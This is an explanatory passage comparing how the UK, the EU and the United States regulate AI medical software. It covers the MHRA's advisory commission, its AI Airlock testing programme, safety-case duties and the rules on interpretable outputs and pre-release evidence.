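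Since June 2025, makers of medical devices have had stricter duties to collect safety data and report serious incidents after a device goes on sale. In England, National Health Service (NHS) standards also require both the supplier of clinical software and the organisation that introduces it to assess hazards and write a safety case. These standards cover local use, which a maker's declaration cannot, but they do not set a required level of accuracy.

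The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Its members include clinicians, technology companies and patient representatives. That December, the commission opened a call for evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to find problems quickly as systems change, and how to divide responsibility between companies, health organisations and individual clinicians. The division of responsibility matters because clinicians often miss errors. The commission can only recommend changes, so the MHRA and the government would have to put them into effect.

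The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how the rules work for real products. Its pilot covered hallucinations, explanations and monitoring after release. The tests could show regulators what evidence to ask for, but taking part does not authorise a product for sale.

### How these rules differ from US law

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
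|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to understand an output | A health professional, if the software is to be exempt from device rules | Deployers of high-risk systems, from August 2028 | No AI-specific rule, only general requirements for instructions and safe use |
| Evidence due before release | None to the FDA for exempt software, and usually equivalence to an earlier product for other devices | A clinical evaluation, which a notified body checks from class IIa upwards | A clinical evaluation, often without outside review for software |

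In the EU, the maker must provide evidence before release even if a professional can review the system's recommendations, whereas in the United States that ability to review can replace the evidence. The AI Act would also require the maker to make outputs interpretable.

Neither the US exemption nor the AI Act's rule on interpretable outputs covers patients. The exemption applies only to software for professionals, and the AI Act requires providers to make outputs interpretable to deployers, a category that excludes people who use an app for personal reasons. A patient in the EU would have to rely on the MDR's requirement that instructions for lay users be easy to understand.
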